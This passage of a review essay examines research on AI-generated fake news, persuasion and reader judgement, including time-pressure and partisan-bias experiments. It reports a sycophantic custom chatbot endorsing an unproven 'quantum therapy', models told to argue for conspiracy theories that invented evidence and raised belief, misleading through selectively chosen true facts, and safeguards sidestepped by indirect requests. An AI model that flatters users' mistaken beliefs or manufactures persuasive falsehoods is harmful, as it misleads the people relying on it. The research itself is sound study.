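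The disagreement with Simon and Altay is partly about why Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had so little measurable effect. Schroeder and colleagues blame the limits of human labour, which made testing and adapting messages slow and expensive. AI would make this much faster and cheaper. Someone who thinks low demand limits the reach of fake news would answer that most of the campaign's posts reached a small group of strong Republicans, and that thousands of new accounts would still have to attract followers among people with little time. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI agents could map social networks and find the communities most likely to listen. They also expect some of the damage to come from people learning that swarms of AI agents exist, since they may then mistake real users for bots.

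Some operators of fake news sites may not need human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which has copied articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few visitors. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects training text for language models. If this works, a false story could reach people through a chatbot even if almost nobody visited the original page, and records of visits to untrustworthy sites would miss that exposure.

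### One-sided questions to chatbots

People who want agreeable news no longer have to find an outlet that publishes it, because they can get an agreeable answer by asking a chatbot for one. In *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, Lopez‐Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025) identify three points at which a user's opinion can affect a conversation with a chatbot.

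Opinion first affects how people word their questions. Someone who asks whether chemotherapy is dangerous will learn mostly about its dangers, whether she uses a search engine or a chatbot, though she might have learned more by asking how its risks compare with its benefits. Opinion also affects which information people select. A search engine's list includes results the user might not have chosen, but a chatbot can combine its material into one answer that suits her, and she may never learn what it left out. Finally, people tend to challenge information they disagree with. Objecting to an article doesn't change it, but a chatbot may change its answer because some models tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy.

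Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues illustrate the danger with two conversations. A hypothetical patient who is afraid of conventional treatment tells a chatbot that she is interested in "quantum therapy", for which there is no good evidence. OpenAI's standard ChatGPT, then running the model o1, responded sympathetically but pointed out the lack of evidence and suggested ways to check the therapy's credibility. The researchers also used a tool that OpenAI offers to ordinary users to make a custom version, which they instructed to be friendlier and more engaging. This version echoed her enthusiasm and did not question the treatment.

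These conversations show that a chatbot can reinforce an opinion, but not how often this happens or whether it changes what real patients believe. The standard version behaved well, so a lot depends on how companies configure their products and which ones people choose. Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues worry that people will prefer chatbots that agree with them, which would be selective exposure, like choosing a newspaper that shares one's views. Researchers would find this harder to measure than visits to websites because the conversations are private.

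Simon and Altay are less worried. They compare a chatbot's mistakes to those of a friend or colleague, which people usually handle without much trouble, and note that developers can add links to reliable sources. They also cite experiments in which conversations with language models reduced belief in conspiracy theories, apparently because the models offered facts and answered people's specific objections. But the researchers had set up the models to argue against the user, which a person who wants reassurance is unlikely to do.

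When Simon and Altay wrote, only about 7% of people in an international survey used generative AI to get news. They expected that share to grow, and growth would affect their argument, which relies on people staying with a few outlets that have good reasons to be accurate. If a chatbot becomes one of those familiar sources, returning to it will protect readers only as far as its answers are reliable. Huo found that some of ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin, which users might never have visited themselves.

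## Whether readers judge AI-written fake news differently from human-written

The four views make different assumptions about how convincing AI-generated fake news is. Its volume, or its fit with readers' opinions, could do harm even if the text were no more convincing than a human forger's. Careful readers, however, would lose their advantage only if AI-generated fakes were more convincing than human-written ones. Researchers can test this directly by showing people false items written by AI and by humans and comparing how often they believe each kind. The experiments below did not label the items, because an "AI-generated" label can itself affect belief.

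### Two early experiments with opposite results

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) had GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, write true and false tweets on 11 subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. They also searched Twitter for existing posts on the same subjects. In an online quiz, 697 people then judged whether tweets were true and whether a person or a machine had written them.

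| Author of the tweets | True tweets believed | False tweets believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 72% | 8% | about 1.99 | about +0.41 |
| GPT-3 | 84% | 11% | about 2.22 | about +0.12 |

People believed slightly more of GPT-3's false tweets than of Twitter users' false tweets, which is why the paper's title says the model disinforms better. But the difference for true tweets was four times as large. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they use average rates for the whole group, but they suggest that readers were, if anything, a little better at telling true from false when GPT-3 had written the tweets, and were less inclined to answer "false". Spitale and colleagues think GPT-3 wrote more clearly than Twitter users, and people did judge its tweets faster, in about 20 seconds rather than 26.

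Bashardoust and colleagues found the opposite for false items a year later. Their 988 participants wrongly rated 49.6% of the human-written claims about COVID-19 as accurate, but only 36.3% of GPT-4's. This 13-point gap is much larger than the three-point gap Spitale and colleagues found, and GPT-4 was the more capable of the two studies' models.

Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the type of text explains the disagreement. Tweets by ordinary users often contain grammatical errors, which may help readers spot the false ones, while false news usually has few such errors whether a person or an AI wrote it. A likelier explanation is the choice of human items. Bashardoust and colleagues took theirs from fact-checking sites and an earlier experiment, so at least some had attracted enough attention to be fact-checked. One was that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had proposed martial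 law to contain the virus. GPT-4's items were its first attempts at "an incorrect statement about COVID-19", and one of them was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or places with low humidity. GPT-4's items were therefore compared with some of the more successful human falsehoods, while GPT-3's had been compared with tweets found through a Twitter search.

People believed the human and AI items to different degrees, but their willingness to share them did not differ significantly (11.59% of the human items and 11.94% of the AI items, p = 0.69). This fits Pennycook and Rand's argument that people often share without thinking about accuracy. It also means that a less believable fake story may spread almost as widely as a more believable one.

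### The same stories by a person and a model

Producing fake news involves inventing a falsehood and writing it up, and AI might be good at one task and poor at the other. Bashardoust and colleagues used GPT-4 for both. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) used AI only for the writing. They collected real and fake stories about the war in Ukraine from news outlets and known sources of misinformation, and made up some additional fakes from familiar false narratives. They gave each headline to GPT-4o and asked for a similar headline, a short text giving more detail, and a picture. Local experts translated the items for a survey of 27,227 people in 27 countries, and nobody saw both the human and AI versions of the same story.

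The table shows how real the items seemed to readers on a scale from 1 to 4. Two of the four values are derived from the paper's averages.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | about 2.57 | 2.63 |
| Fake news | 2.12 | about 2.18 |
| Difference | about 0.45 | about 0.45 |

People found the AI items very slightly more credible than the human-written ones, although Stefkovics and Gere had predicted they would find them less credible. The difference was about the same for real and fake news, so readers told real from fake about equally well whether AI or a human had written the items. Willingness to share was almost identical, at 31% for AI items and 29% for human ones.

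Their prompt asked GPT-4o to add detail, which might explain even this small advantage. Ding and Ge found that added detail, accurate or not, can make a story more credible. The translators may also have removed differences in style between the two authors. The 24 items, all about one war, are also a narrow sample of news.

People who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test were better at telling real news from fake, as Pennycook and Rand would expect, and they kept this advantage when GPT-4o wrote the fakes. Whether a human or GPT-4o wrote the fakes made little difference to anyone's answers. However, the GPT-4o fakes made much the same claims as the human versions, so the experiment does not show what would happen if AI also came up with more plausible lies.

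Software can measure differences between AI-written and human-written text. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* examined true and false news in Portuguese and found that three models wrote more formally and more positively than people. Readers may not use such differences much. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), true stories about South Africa were generally easier to read and more positive than GPT-4o's false ones, but participants' credibility ratings did not consistently follow either quality. South Africans were better than other participants at recognising true news about their country but worse at recognising GPT-4o's fakes. The researchers attributed both results to South Africans' greater trust, which in signal detection theory is a lower threshold for believing a story.

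Rewriting by AI can also remove signs of doubt. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one to another about a hundred times. Readers rated the resulting versions half a point to a full point more credible than the originals on a seven-point scale, even when the original was full of hedges. Few news stories go through so many rewrites, and the effect on what readers intended to do was smaller. But rewriting could still make an uncertain report sound confident without anyone intending to lie.

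### Telling who wrote it

Many reports that people "cannot detect" AI-generated fake news concern authorship, which is a separate question from belief. Spitale and colleagues asked both. Their participants called 63% of the tweets by people human-written, and also 63% of GPT-3's. They leaned towards "human" and had no ability to tell the two apart. Yet the same people rejected about nine in ten false tweets by either author. They failed to recognise the machine and still recognised the falsehood, probably because one doesn't need to know who wrote a tweet to know that the Earth is not flat. (Most of them had a degree and had chosen to take the quiz, so other readers might do worse.)

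Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, asked visitors to JudgeGPT, their news-rating website, how legitimate and how human news items seemed. In 918 ratings by 154 people, they found no significant difference between human-written and AI-written items on either question. GPT-4's text seemed much more human than that of six other models. It averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine), while the next model scored 0.44.

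This is weak evidence that the two kinds of text are equally convincing, because the study was small and could have missed a real difference. Its other main findings are correlations between people's characteristics and their answers. In a follow-up with 2,318 ratings, Loth and colleagues again found no significant difference in perceived authorship, but GPT-4 no longer had an apparent lead, and all the models scored between 0.44 and 0.55.

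The follow-up is weaker than its size suggests, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the ratings split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human-written text, too few to rule out a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. The reported numbers also conflict, because 1,054 people each rating at least five items, as the paper says they did, would have produced more than 5,000 ratings.

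In a third report from the same platform, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), people were right about machine authorship 58.4% of the time and about falsehood 68.1% of the time. They recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake items as machine-written, but only 44.6% of AI-written true ones. Some people may have guessed that a machine wrote an item because they found its claim implausible. The paper's percentages are not fully consistent with each other, so small differences between them mean little.

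Most other studies also find that authorship is hard to guess. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly better than chance, while all three on voices were. But many of these studies had fewer than 30 judges, so they could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the difference. In one of the studies, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know.

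*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports experiments on 2,340 people with 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024). The texts made invented claims about British politicians or gave false voting information for particular places, the kind of local detail that foreign propagandists have often got wrong. Participants judged text from nearly all the models released since 2022 to be human-written more than half the time, and they did so more often for two of these models than for text written by people.

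*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a finding that people who use language models every day for writing can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to the clues. Training other people raised their accuracy to only about 55%. Readers may also become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. In the Japanese experiment *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, only 31.5% of judgements correctly identified human text. Participants could also answer "undecided", which makes the figure look worse beside Spitale and colleagues' 63%, but they clearly did not share the earlier tendency to answer "human".

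### Realistic images

In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) took 20 pictures that people had made with the image generator Midjourney and wrote a false headline to match each one. They added 20 true headlines with real photographs. All the headlines were about non-political subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. The 212 participants first rated how realistic and surprising each picture was and how much evidence it gave for its headline. Then they rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

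Average belief was 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones, so people were not very good at telling them apart. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence, while surprise made no difference.

Every false headline in the experiment had an AI image and every true headline had a real photograph, so the experiment does not compare AI images with human-made ones. It also does not establish that realistic images make people believe headlines, because the same people rated both realism and belief, and someone who finds a story plausible may look at its picture less critically. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to show the same headline with a realistic fake image to some people and a less realistic one to others.

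Looking closely at the pictures may have helped a little. Another 150 people rated the headlines without first assessing the pictures, and they believed the false ones more, by 0.28 points, with no difference for the true ones. However, this comparison is between separate experiments, and the result only just reached significance (p = 0.041). Scores on the cognitive reflection test did not predict discernment here. This is some evidence against the view that reflection generally protects readers, though a sample of 212 people could be too small to detect a modest link.

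### Conversations that change beliefs

A chatbot has advantages over a headline. A reader can tell it what she doubts, and it can respond to those doubts. It can also keep offering evidence, whereas a headline usually contains only one claim. And because she has to read each reply to continue the conversation, she is less likely to skim it than a post in a feed.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how far conversations with an AI model can mislead people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The models could invent evidence, except in the third row of this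 table.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truthful arguments did not consistently change people's beliefs more than misleading ones. With GPT-4o, the two had about the same effect unless the model had to be accurate, and which had the larger effect varied among the newer models. People also rated GPT-4o higher for new information and strong arguments when it misled them. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check facts during a conversation, so a false claim is as persuasive as a true one if it looks like evidence.

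Some results were more encouraging. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 7% that far. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. Everyone who had been misled received this correction immediately, whereas fact checks rarely reached the readers of fake news in Guess, Nyhan and Reifler's browsing records.

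Arguing against a false theory also had clearly more effect on what people said they would post than arguing for one. After the newer models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for a theory raised that share by less than nine points with either Claude or Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, at least when they have just thought about the subject for several minutes. In sharing experiments, by contrast, people decide quickly and often seem to forget about accuracy.

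Accurate statements can also mislead. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when instructed to be truthful, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately would find few errors.

These numbers can't be compared with those from headline experiments. In Costello and colleagues' study, the 13-point rise is how much more confident unsure people became in a theory they had picked themselves, while the 13-point gap in Bashardoust and colleagues' experiment is how much more of one set of claims people accepted than of another. Costello and colleagues also chose people who were open to persuasion and measured the effect straight after the conversation. The effect might be much smaller for convinced believers and firm sceptics.

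Costello and colleagues also did not test human persuaders, so their experiments do not show that AI is better at this than people are. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI and human persuaders directly, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is small and not statistically significant. The studies varied a good deal, and most concerned ordinary persuasion on politics or health rather than fake news. Still, they give no reason to think that the models tested, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were generally more persuasive than a person making a similar case, although a model can hold thousands of conversations at once.

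### The age of the models

Researchers need months to run and publish an experiment, and many choose a model that is already old. For example, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) was published in October 2026 but used false claims written by GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. Without any training, the American participants ranked a true claim above a false one 76% of the time. They could often recognise GPT-4o's false claims, but the experiment included no human-written ones, so we can't tell whether those would have been easier to recognise.

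| Study | Newest model tested | Human-written fakes for comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | Yes |
| Loth and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes, but few in the follow-up |
| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o | Yes |
| Guo, Ye and colleagues | GPT-4o | No |
| Costello and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 | No |

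All the models used in the direct comparisons are at least two years old, and even the four newest in the table now have successors. The models' age matters more for some findings than for others. Readers were already close to chance at telling who wrote a text, so better models can hardly make them much worse. Belief in a rewritten story may not change much either, because GPT-4o already wrote as credibly as people and a better model would still be rewriting the same claim.

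Bashardoust and colleagues' result is the most likely to be out of date, because it depended on GPT-4's ability to invent a convincing lie from a one-line prompt. Newer models are better at reasoning about what an audience will find plausible. A forger can also ask for a hundred lies and keep the best, which would have narrowed the gap even in 2023. Long articles and pictures leave more room for improvement than headlines, since they contain more details to get wrong.

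Newer models have already been more persuasive in conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than 20 points, compared with about 12 for standard GPT-4o, though the comparison is not exact because the experiments recruited their participants separately. Newer models were also more effective at arguing against the theories.

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it complied in only 21.4% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Such refusals protect people who use that chatbot, but they do much less against fake articles, because a forger can choose another model or may only need to reword the request. GPT-4o rejected direct requests for fake news about South Africa, but the researchers who made them got their stories by asking less directly.

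## Whether volume and time pressure make readers worse judges

People who blame readers' mistakes on the volume of news and people who blame inattention both expect hurried readers to do worse. The first group thinks readers have too little time for each story, while the second thinks they have the time but don't use it to think. Experiments that limit reading or answering time test whether hurried readers do worse, but they are less useful for showing which group is right.

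### Live news on a phone

The most realistic of these experiments, reported in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026), took place on people's own phones. For two weeks in spring 2024, 110 people received three news items a day. The items came live from the German news service Tagesschau or from BBC News, and each had a headline and at most three sentences. As soon as a story appeared, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of it and a false version of the same length. Each participant saw the original, the paraphrase or the false version at random, so about a third of the items were false.

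The time limit was also assigned at random. When there was a limit, the text disappeared after seven seconds, but people had unlimited time to rate how likely it was to be correct, from 1 to 5. Otherwise, the text stayed on the screen beside the questions. The study covered 432 stories and 4,189 ratings. The table shows the average ratings implied by the paper's statistical model.

| | No time limit | Seven seconds to read |
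|---|---|---|
| True items | 3.65 | 3.59 |
| False items | 2.56 | 2.77 |
| Difference | 1.09 | 0.82 |

The time limit cut the difference in ratings between true and false items by about a quarter. Most of the change came from false items, which people rated about 0.2 points higher when hurried. The small drop for true items was not statistically significant. People gave originals and paraphrases similar ratings, so AI rewriting did not make a true story less believable.

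Some hurried readers became less sure and others became more wrong. They rated false items "extremely unlikely" less often and chose every other answer more often, including "extremely likely". They were also less inclined to rate true items as likely. The view that too much content leaves readers unsure predicts the loss of confidence, but not that more people would firmly believe a false story.

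Shevchenko and colleagues suggest that hurried readers thought less analytically. They may also have read less. At about four words a second, they could read fewer than 30 words in seven seconds, and a headline with three sentences can easily be longer than that. GPT-4 had altered real stories, so someone who ran out of time might have read only the parts that were still true. That would explain why the seven-second limit affected false items more than true ones. Hurried readers also had to answer from memory, while the others could look back at the text.

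One result fits this explanation. After rating each item, participants learned whether it was true and could click through to the original story. They clicked more often after a false item when they had seen it for only seven seconds, perhaps because they had not managed to read it properly.

The time limit did not significantly change what participants were willing to share. They were willing to share only 11% of true items and 7% of false ones, which left little room for an effect to show. They also rated accuracy just before the sharing question, which works much like an accuracy prompt. Shevchenko and colleagues think this constant attention to accuracy may have made the effects of haste look smaller than they are in ordinary life. The participants were students at the University of Konstanz, and 96 of the 110 were women, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other readers.

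### Second thoughts and a countdown

*Samply Stream API* (Shevchenko and Reips, 2025) describes the phone study as a conceptual replication of an experiment in *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020). In that experiment, about 600 Americans judged each of 16 political headlines twice. The first time, they had seven seconds to answer while also remembering a pattern of five dots in a grid. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit or memory task. Another 400 or so people judged each headline once, with no time pressure.

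When people had time to reconsider, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. In an earlier test with 623 people and non-political headlines, people were also better at telling true headlines from false ones after reconsidering.

Asking people the same question twice may suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. Bago, Rand and Pennycook acknowledge in a later paper, *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, that experiments linking thought to more accurate beliefs may suffer from such effects or lack suitable control groups. The 2020 experiment partly guarded against this, because people who answered only once and without hurry also believed fewer false headlines than the hurried group did in its first answers. But everyone who faced the deadline also had to remember the dots, so the experiment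 cannot separate the effect of haste from that of distraction.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested time pressure alone. They showed 760 Americans 32 headlines, half of them false, and paid a small bonus for each correct answer. About half the participants had no time limit. The rest saw a countdown and lost the bonus for any headline they had not judged within six seconds. Participants with the time limit got 69.6% of their answers right, compared with 72.7% for those without one.

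The three experiments agree about false news and differ somewhat about true news.

| | Time limit | False share of items | Effect on belief in false news | Effect on belief in true news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bago and colleagues | 7 seconds to answer, plus a memory task | Half | Higher | Lower only when it went against the reader's politics |
| Sultan and colleagues | 6 seconds to answer | Half | Higher | Lower |
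| Shevchenko and colleagues | 7 seconds to read, unlimited time to answer | About a third | Higher | No significant change |

### Discernment or response bias

In all three experiments, the gap between readers' belief in true and false news shrank under time pressure, so haste lowers discernment. None found that hurried readers believed more of both, which might have meant only that they had become more trusting.

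It is less clear whether haste also changes response bias. Only Sultan and colleagues estimated bias separately from the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. For headlines that people did not recognise, that ability (d′) fell from 1.44 to 1.17 under time pressure. People leaned towards answering "false" in both conditions, with a criterion c of 0.39 without the time limit and 0.34 with it, a difference within the margin of error. By these estimates, a typical reader would accept about 63% of true headlines and 13% of false ones with unlimited time, and about 60% and 18% when hurried.

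The other two experiments are consistent with a small shift towards answering "true", because belief in false news rose by more than belief in true news fell. Sultan and colleagues' result is the best evidence on whether such a shift occurs, since they designed their analysis to test for it and did not add a memory task. Haste seems mainly to make readers less discerning, with little or no change in their general willingness to believe.

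Haste did not make people rely much more on their opinions either. Sultan and colleagues found that participants more readily accepted headlines that matched their politics, but time pressure did not change the size of this preference. Bago and colleagues found the same political gap in first and second answers. The main exception was that the hurried group believed fewer true headlines that went against their politics than the group that answered only once. This is weak support for the idea that overloaded readers fall back on what they already think.

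Familiarity is another shortcut that hurried readers might use. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people were much more likely to accept headlines they thought they had seen before, and in the phone study, people rated items they said they had heard about around one point higher. Both differences were several times larger than the effect of haste. But time pressure slightly weakened the effect of familiarity in the experiment, perhaps because hurried readers didn't have time to notice that a headline seemed familiar.

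### How much of the problem is haste

In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people with a time limit made about one more mistake in 32 headlines than people with unlimited time, who made nearly nine. Time pressure therefore explains only about a tenth of the mistakes that hurried people made, at least with this limit.

A stricter limit might have done more harm. In a pilot test without a deadline, the median answer took 6.9 seconds, so six seconds was only slightly less than many people would have used. Such short times are fairly realistic for a news feed. *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief, fleeting bursts* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on a study of nearly five million phone screenshots, in which most political content appeared for only a few seconds at a time. Such times are less realistic for whole articles. In Guess, Nyhan and Reifler's browsing records, visitors to untrustworthy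 sites spent about a minute on an article.

In the pilot, people typically spent about seven seconds on a headline, although they could have taken a minute and had nothing else to read. That looks more like inattention than overload. Bago and colleagues' participants improved when they got a second chance to think, which suggests that some of the pilot's quick answers were careless. But many mistakes would remain however long people thought, because a headline often does not contain enough information to show whether it is true.

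In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people who scored high on the cognitive reflection test were better at telling true from false, and the deadline did not noticeably reduce their lead. If the test measured only a willingness to stop and think, the six-second deadline should have removed much of that lead. Perhaps these people also know more or have better first impressions. Bago and colleagues' results fit both this explanation and a willingness to stop and think, since high scorers were already more discerning in their hurried answers and their lead grew in their second ones.

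### Fatigue over a session

Readers may also become worse judges as they read more items, even if they have plenty of time for each one. Loth and colleagues report in *Industrialized Deception* that detection of fake items on their JudgeGPT website fell by 10.2 percentage points under sustained exposure, while the ability to recognise machine authorship stayed relatively stable. They call this asymmetric cognitive fatigue and attribute it to the effort that careful judgement requires.

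A 10-point fall would be a larger effect than Sultan and colleagues found for time pressure, but it is harder to interpret. It concerns only fake items, so it may reflect a change in response bias rather than a loss of discernment. Visitors to the website also chose how long to continue, so those who judged many items may have differed from those who left early.

The smaller data set in *Eroding the Truth-Default* does not settle the matter. Loth and colleagues plotted average scores by the order in which people gave them and found that the legitimacy score dropped late in the session, which they describe as possible fatigue or growing scepticism. But the paper says in one place that a higher score means "legitimate" and in another that it means "fake", so the drop could mean either more suspicion or more trust. Participants also judged only about six items each on average, which left little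 time to get tired.

Loth and colleagues interpret a fall in the authorship score early in the sessions as evidence that people learned to recognise AI text. On their scale, a lower score means "more human", so the fall could just as well mean that people were mistaking more AI text for human writing. An average score cannot show whether people are improving unless it is compared with the true author, human or AI, of each item.

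Researchers could test fatigue more directly by giving everyone the same number of items in random order and calculating d′ and c separately for the beginning and end of the session. Participants in Sultan and colleagues' experiment could take a break after 16 headlines, and those in Shevchenko and colleagues' saw only three items a day, so neither experiment demanded much stamina.

### The retracted model of overload

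In the best-known research linking overload to false news, *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017) simulated a social network instead of studying human readers. They tested whether good posts would spread further than bad ones if everyone preferred the good ones.

Every post in the model has a quality, which could stand for truthfulness, originality or beauty. At each step, a simulated user either writes a new post or reshares one from its feed. The user looks only at the most recent posts, for example the top ten, and is more likely to share the better ones. If it looks at two posts with qualities of 0.8 and 0.2, it will share the better one four times out of five. A user who looks at only ten posts cannot reshare the eleventh, however good it is.

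Qiu and colleagues then varied how often simulated users wrote new posts, which determined the information load, and how many posts they looked at before sharing. The ranking of posts by popularity matched the ranking by quality less closely when users wrote more new posts or looked at fewer posts before sharing. This happened because users missed good posts and, when they wrote more new ones, spent fewer turns choosing between existing posts. They did not become worse at judging the posts they saw.

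To make the model more realistic, Qiu and colleagues took the rate of new posts from Twitter and people's scrolling habits from Tumblr. They concluded that, with these data, low-quality information was just as likely to go viral as high-quality. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2017, and dozens of news outlets covered it.

That conclusion was wrong. Lee reports in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* that one of the researchers found errors in the calculations in the spring of 2018, and that the team asked the journal to withdraw the paper. The journal retracted it on 7 January 2019. An editor's note added to Akpan (2017), *Study retracted*, gives the causes as a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling. According to the retraction notice, quoted by IFLScience, high-quality posts varied much more widely in popularity in the corrected figure, while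 low-quality posts "do not become popular".

According to the notice, the other results remain valid. Overload and limited attention still weaken the link between quality and popularity in the model, but they do not give bad posts the same chance of going viral as good ones. Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers, told Lee that limited attention matters but does not seem enough by itself to explain why misinformation spreads. He still thought data from Facebook and Twitter showed false news spreading more easily, and expected other factors such as bots to help explain it.

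The surviving result applies only to simulated users who follow the model's rules. The editor's note in Akpan's article goes further, saying that the more overwhelmed people are, the more likely they are to share low-quality information. Menczer had been more careful in 2017, when he told Akpan that the system, more than individuals, lost the ability to tell good information from bad. The model therefore supports an argument about which posts reach readers, but it does not show whether overload makes readers worse judges of what they see.

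### Less time, more items and more falsehood

Arguments about AI and overload often combine three changes: readers have less time for each item, they face more items, and a larger share of those items is false. Each change can happen without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Bago, Sultan and Shevchenko and their colleagues varied the time per item. Their results apply to volume only if readers with more news spend less time on each story. Someone with half an hour for news has a minute for each of 30 stories but only 15 seconds for each of 120. However, she could read 30 of the 120 at her usual pace and ignore the rest. Her judgement would then be as good as before, and the effect of volume would depend on which stories she skipped.

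Sultan and colleagues considered giving people a fixed amount of time for all the headlines and letting them divide it up. This would be more like real reading, but they worried that people would run out of time near the end, making the results difficult to analyse. Varying the number of headlines in this design would test volume much more directly than a countdown does.

None of the three experiments varied the number of items. The closest evidence from human readers is the fatigue reported from JudgeGPT, where people chose how much to read. Qiu and colleagues varied the load, but only for simulated users. The feeling of overload also doesn't depend only on quantity. Aalto University's *Fragmented phone use — not total screen time — is the main driver* describes a seven-month study in which frequent, short phone checks were more closely linked to feeling overloaded than total screen time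 was. The study did not test how well people judged news.

The share of false items also stayed fixed within each experiment, at half in the two earlier experiments and about a third in the phone study. Both shares are probably far above what most people encounter. Comparing the studies would not isolate the effect of this share, because they also differed in their participants, their items and how they limited time. Sultan and colleagues suspect that the share affects response bias. Their participants leaned towards answering "false" with or without the countdown, possibly because they expected many of the headlines to be fake, and might have been more trusting if most had been true.

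As the earlier arithmetic showed, a rise in the share of news that is false could do considerable damage even if readers' judgement stayed the same. Sultan and colleagues' estimates imply that if 5% of the news is false, time pressure would raise the false share of what a typical reader believes from about 1.1% to 1.5%. If 20% of the news is false, that share is about 5% even without time pressure. This assumes that the reader accepts the same proportion of true items, and the same proportion of false ones, in both cases, although someone who noticed the increase would probably become more suspicious.

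## How far prior opinion changes the verdict, and why

Time pressure hardly changed how much readers favoured news that suited their politics, and this preference affects belief more than haste does. Manghi measured the preference with both human-written and AI-generated fakes. With bigger studies, we can compare the effect of a headline's politics with the effect of its truth.

### The experiment in Rome

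Manghi's 76 participants each judged 30 short news items at a university laboratory, ten in each of three rounds. Three missing answers left 2,277 decisions. The false items in the first round were human-written claims that had circulated publicly before fact-checkers debunked them. GPT-4 wrote the false items for the other two rounds, but nobody told the participants this. In the last round, every item also came with an AI system's estimate of the probability that it was true. Participants also did not know that this system was Grok, xAI's chatbot. Manghi paid each participant €3, then drew one of their decisions from each round at random and added €5 for each correct one.

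| Round | Correct answers | False items accepted (share of all decisions) | True items rejected (share of all decisions) | Extra errors per unit of congruence bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written fakes | 81.8% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 6.3 points |
| Undisclosed GPT-4 fakes | 83.8% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |
| GPT-4 fakes, with an AI truth score | 80.4% | 7.5% | 12.3% | 15.2 points |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People judged GPT-4's fake news about as accurately as fake news written by humans, and seeing an AI truth score did not make them more accurate.

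The last column uses Manghi's congruence-bias index, which measures how strongly a reader's opinion pushes her towards the wrong answer. For a false story, the index equals the story's congruence, the score from −1 to +1 that combines the reader's position with the side the story helps. For a true story, the index is the congruence with its sign reversed, because the wrong answer is to reject the story, and readers are more tempted to reject stories that go against their opinion.

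A reader who answers 8 out of 10 on restricting immigration has a position of 0.6. For her, a false story about excessive migration scores +0.6 on the index, and so does a true story that favours open borders. Over all three rounds, one unit of the index added 7.8 percentage points to the error rate, so she is about 4.7 points more likely to misjudge either story than if she had no opinion. A false story that favours open borders scores −0.6, and she is 4.7 points less likely to misjudge it. She is therefore about 9 points more likely to misjudge a false story that suits her opinion than one that doesn't. For someone at either end of the scale, the difference would be nearly 16 points. These effects are substantial, given that the overall error rate was about 18%.

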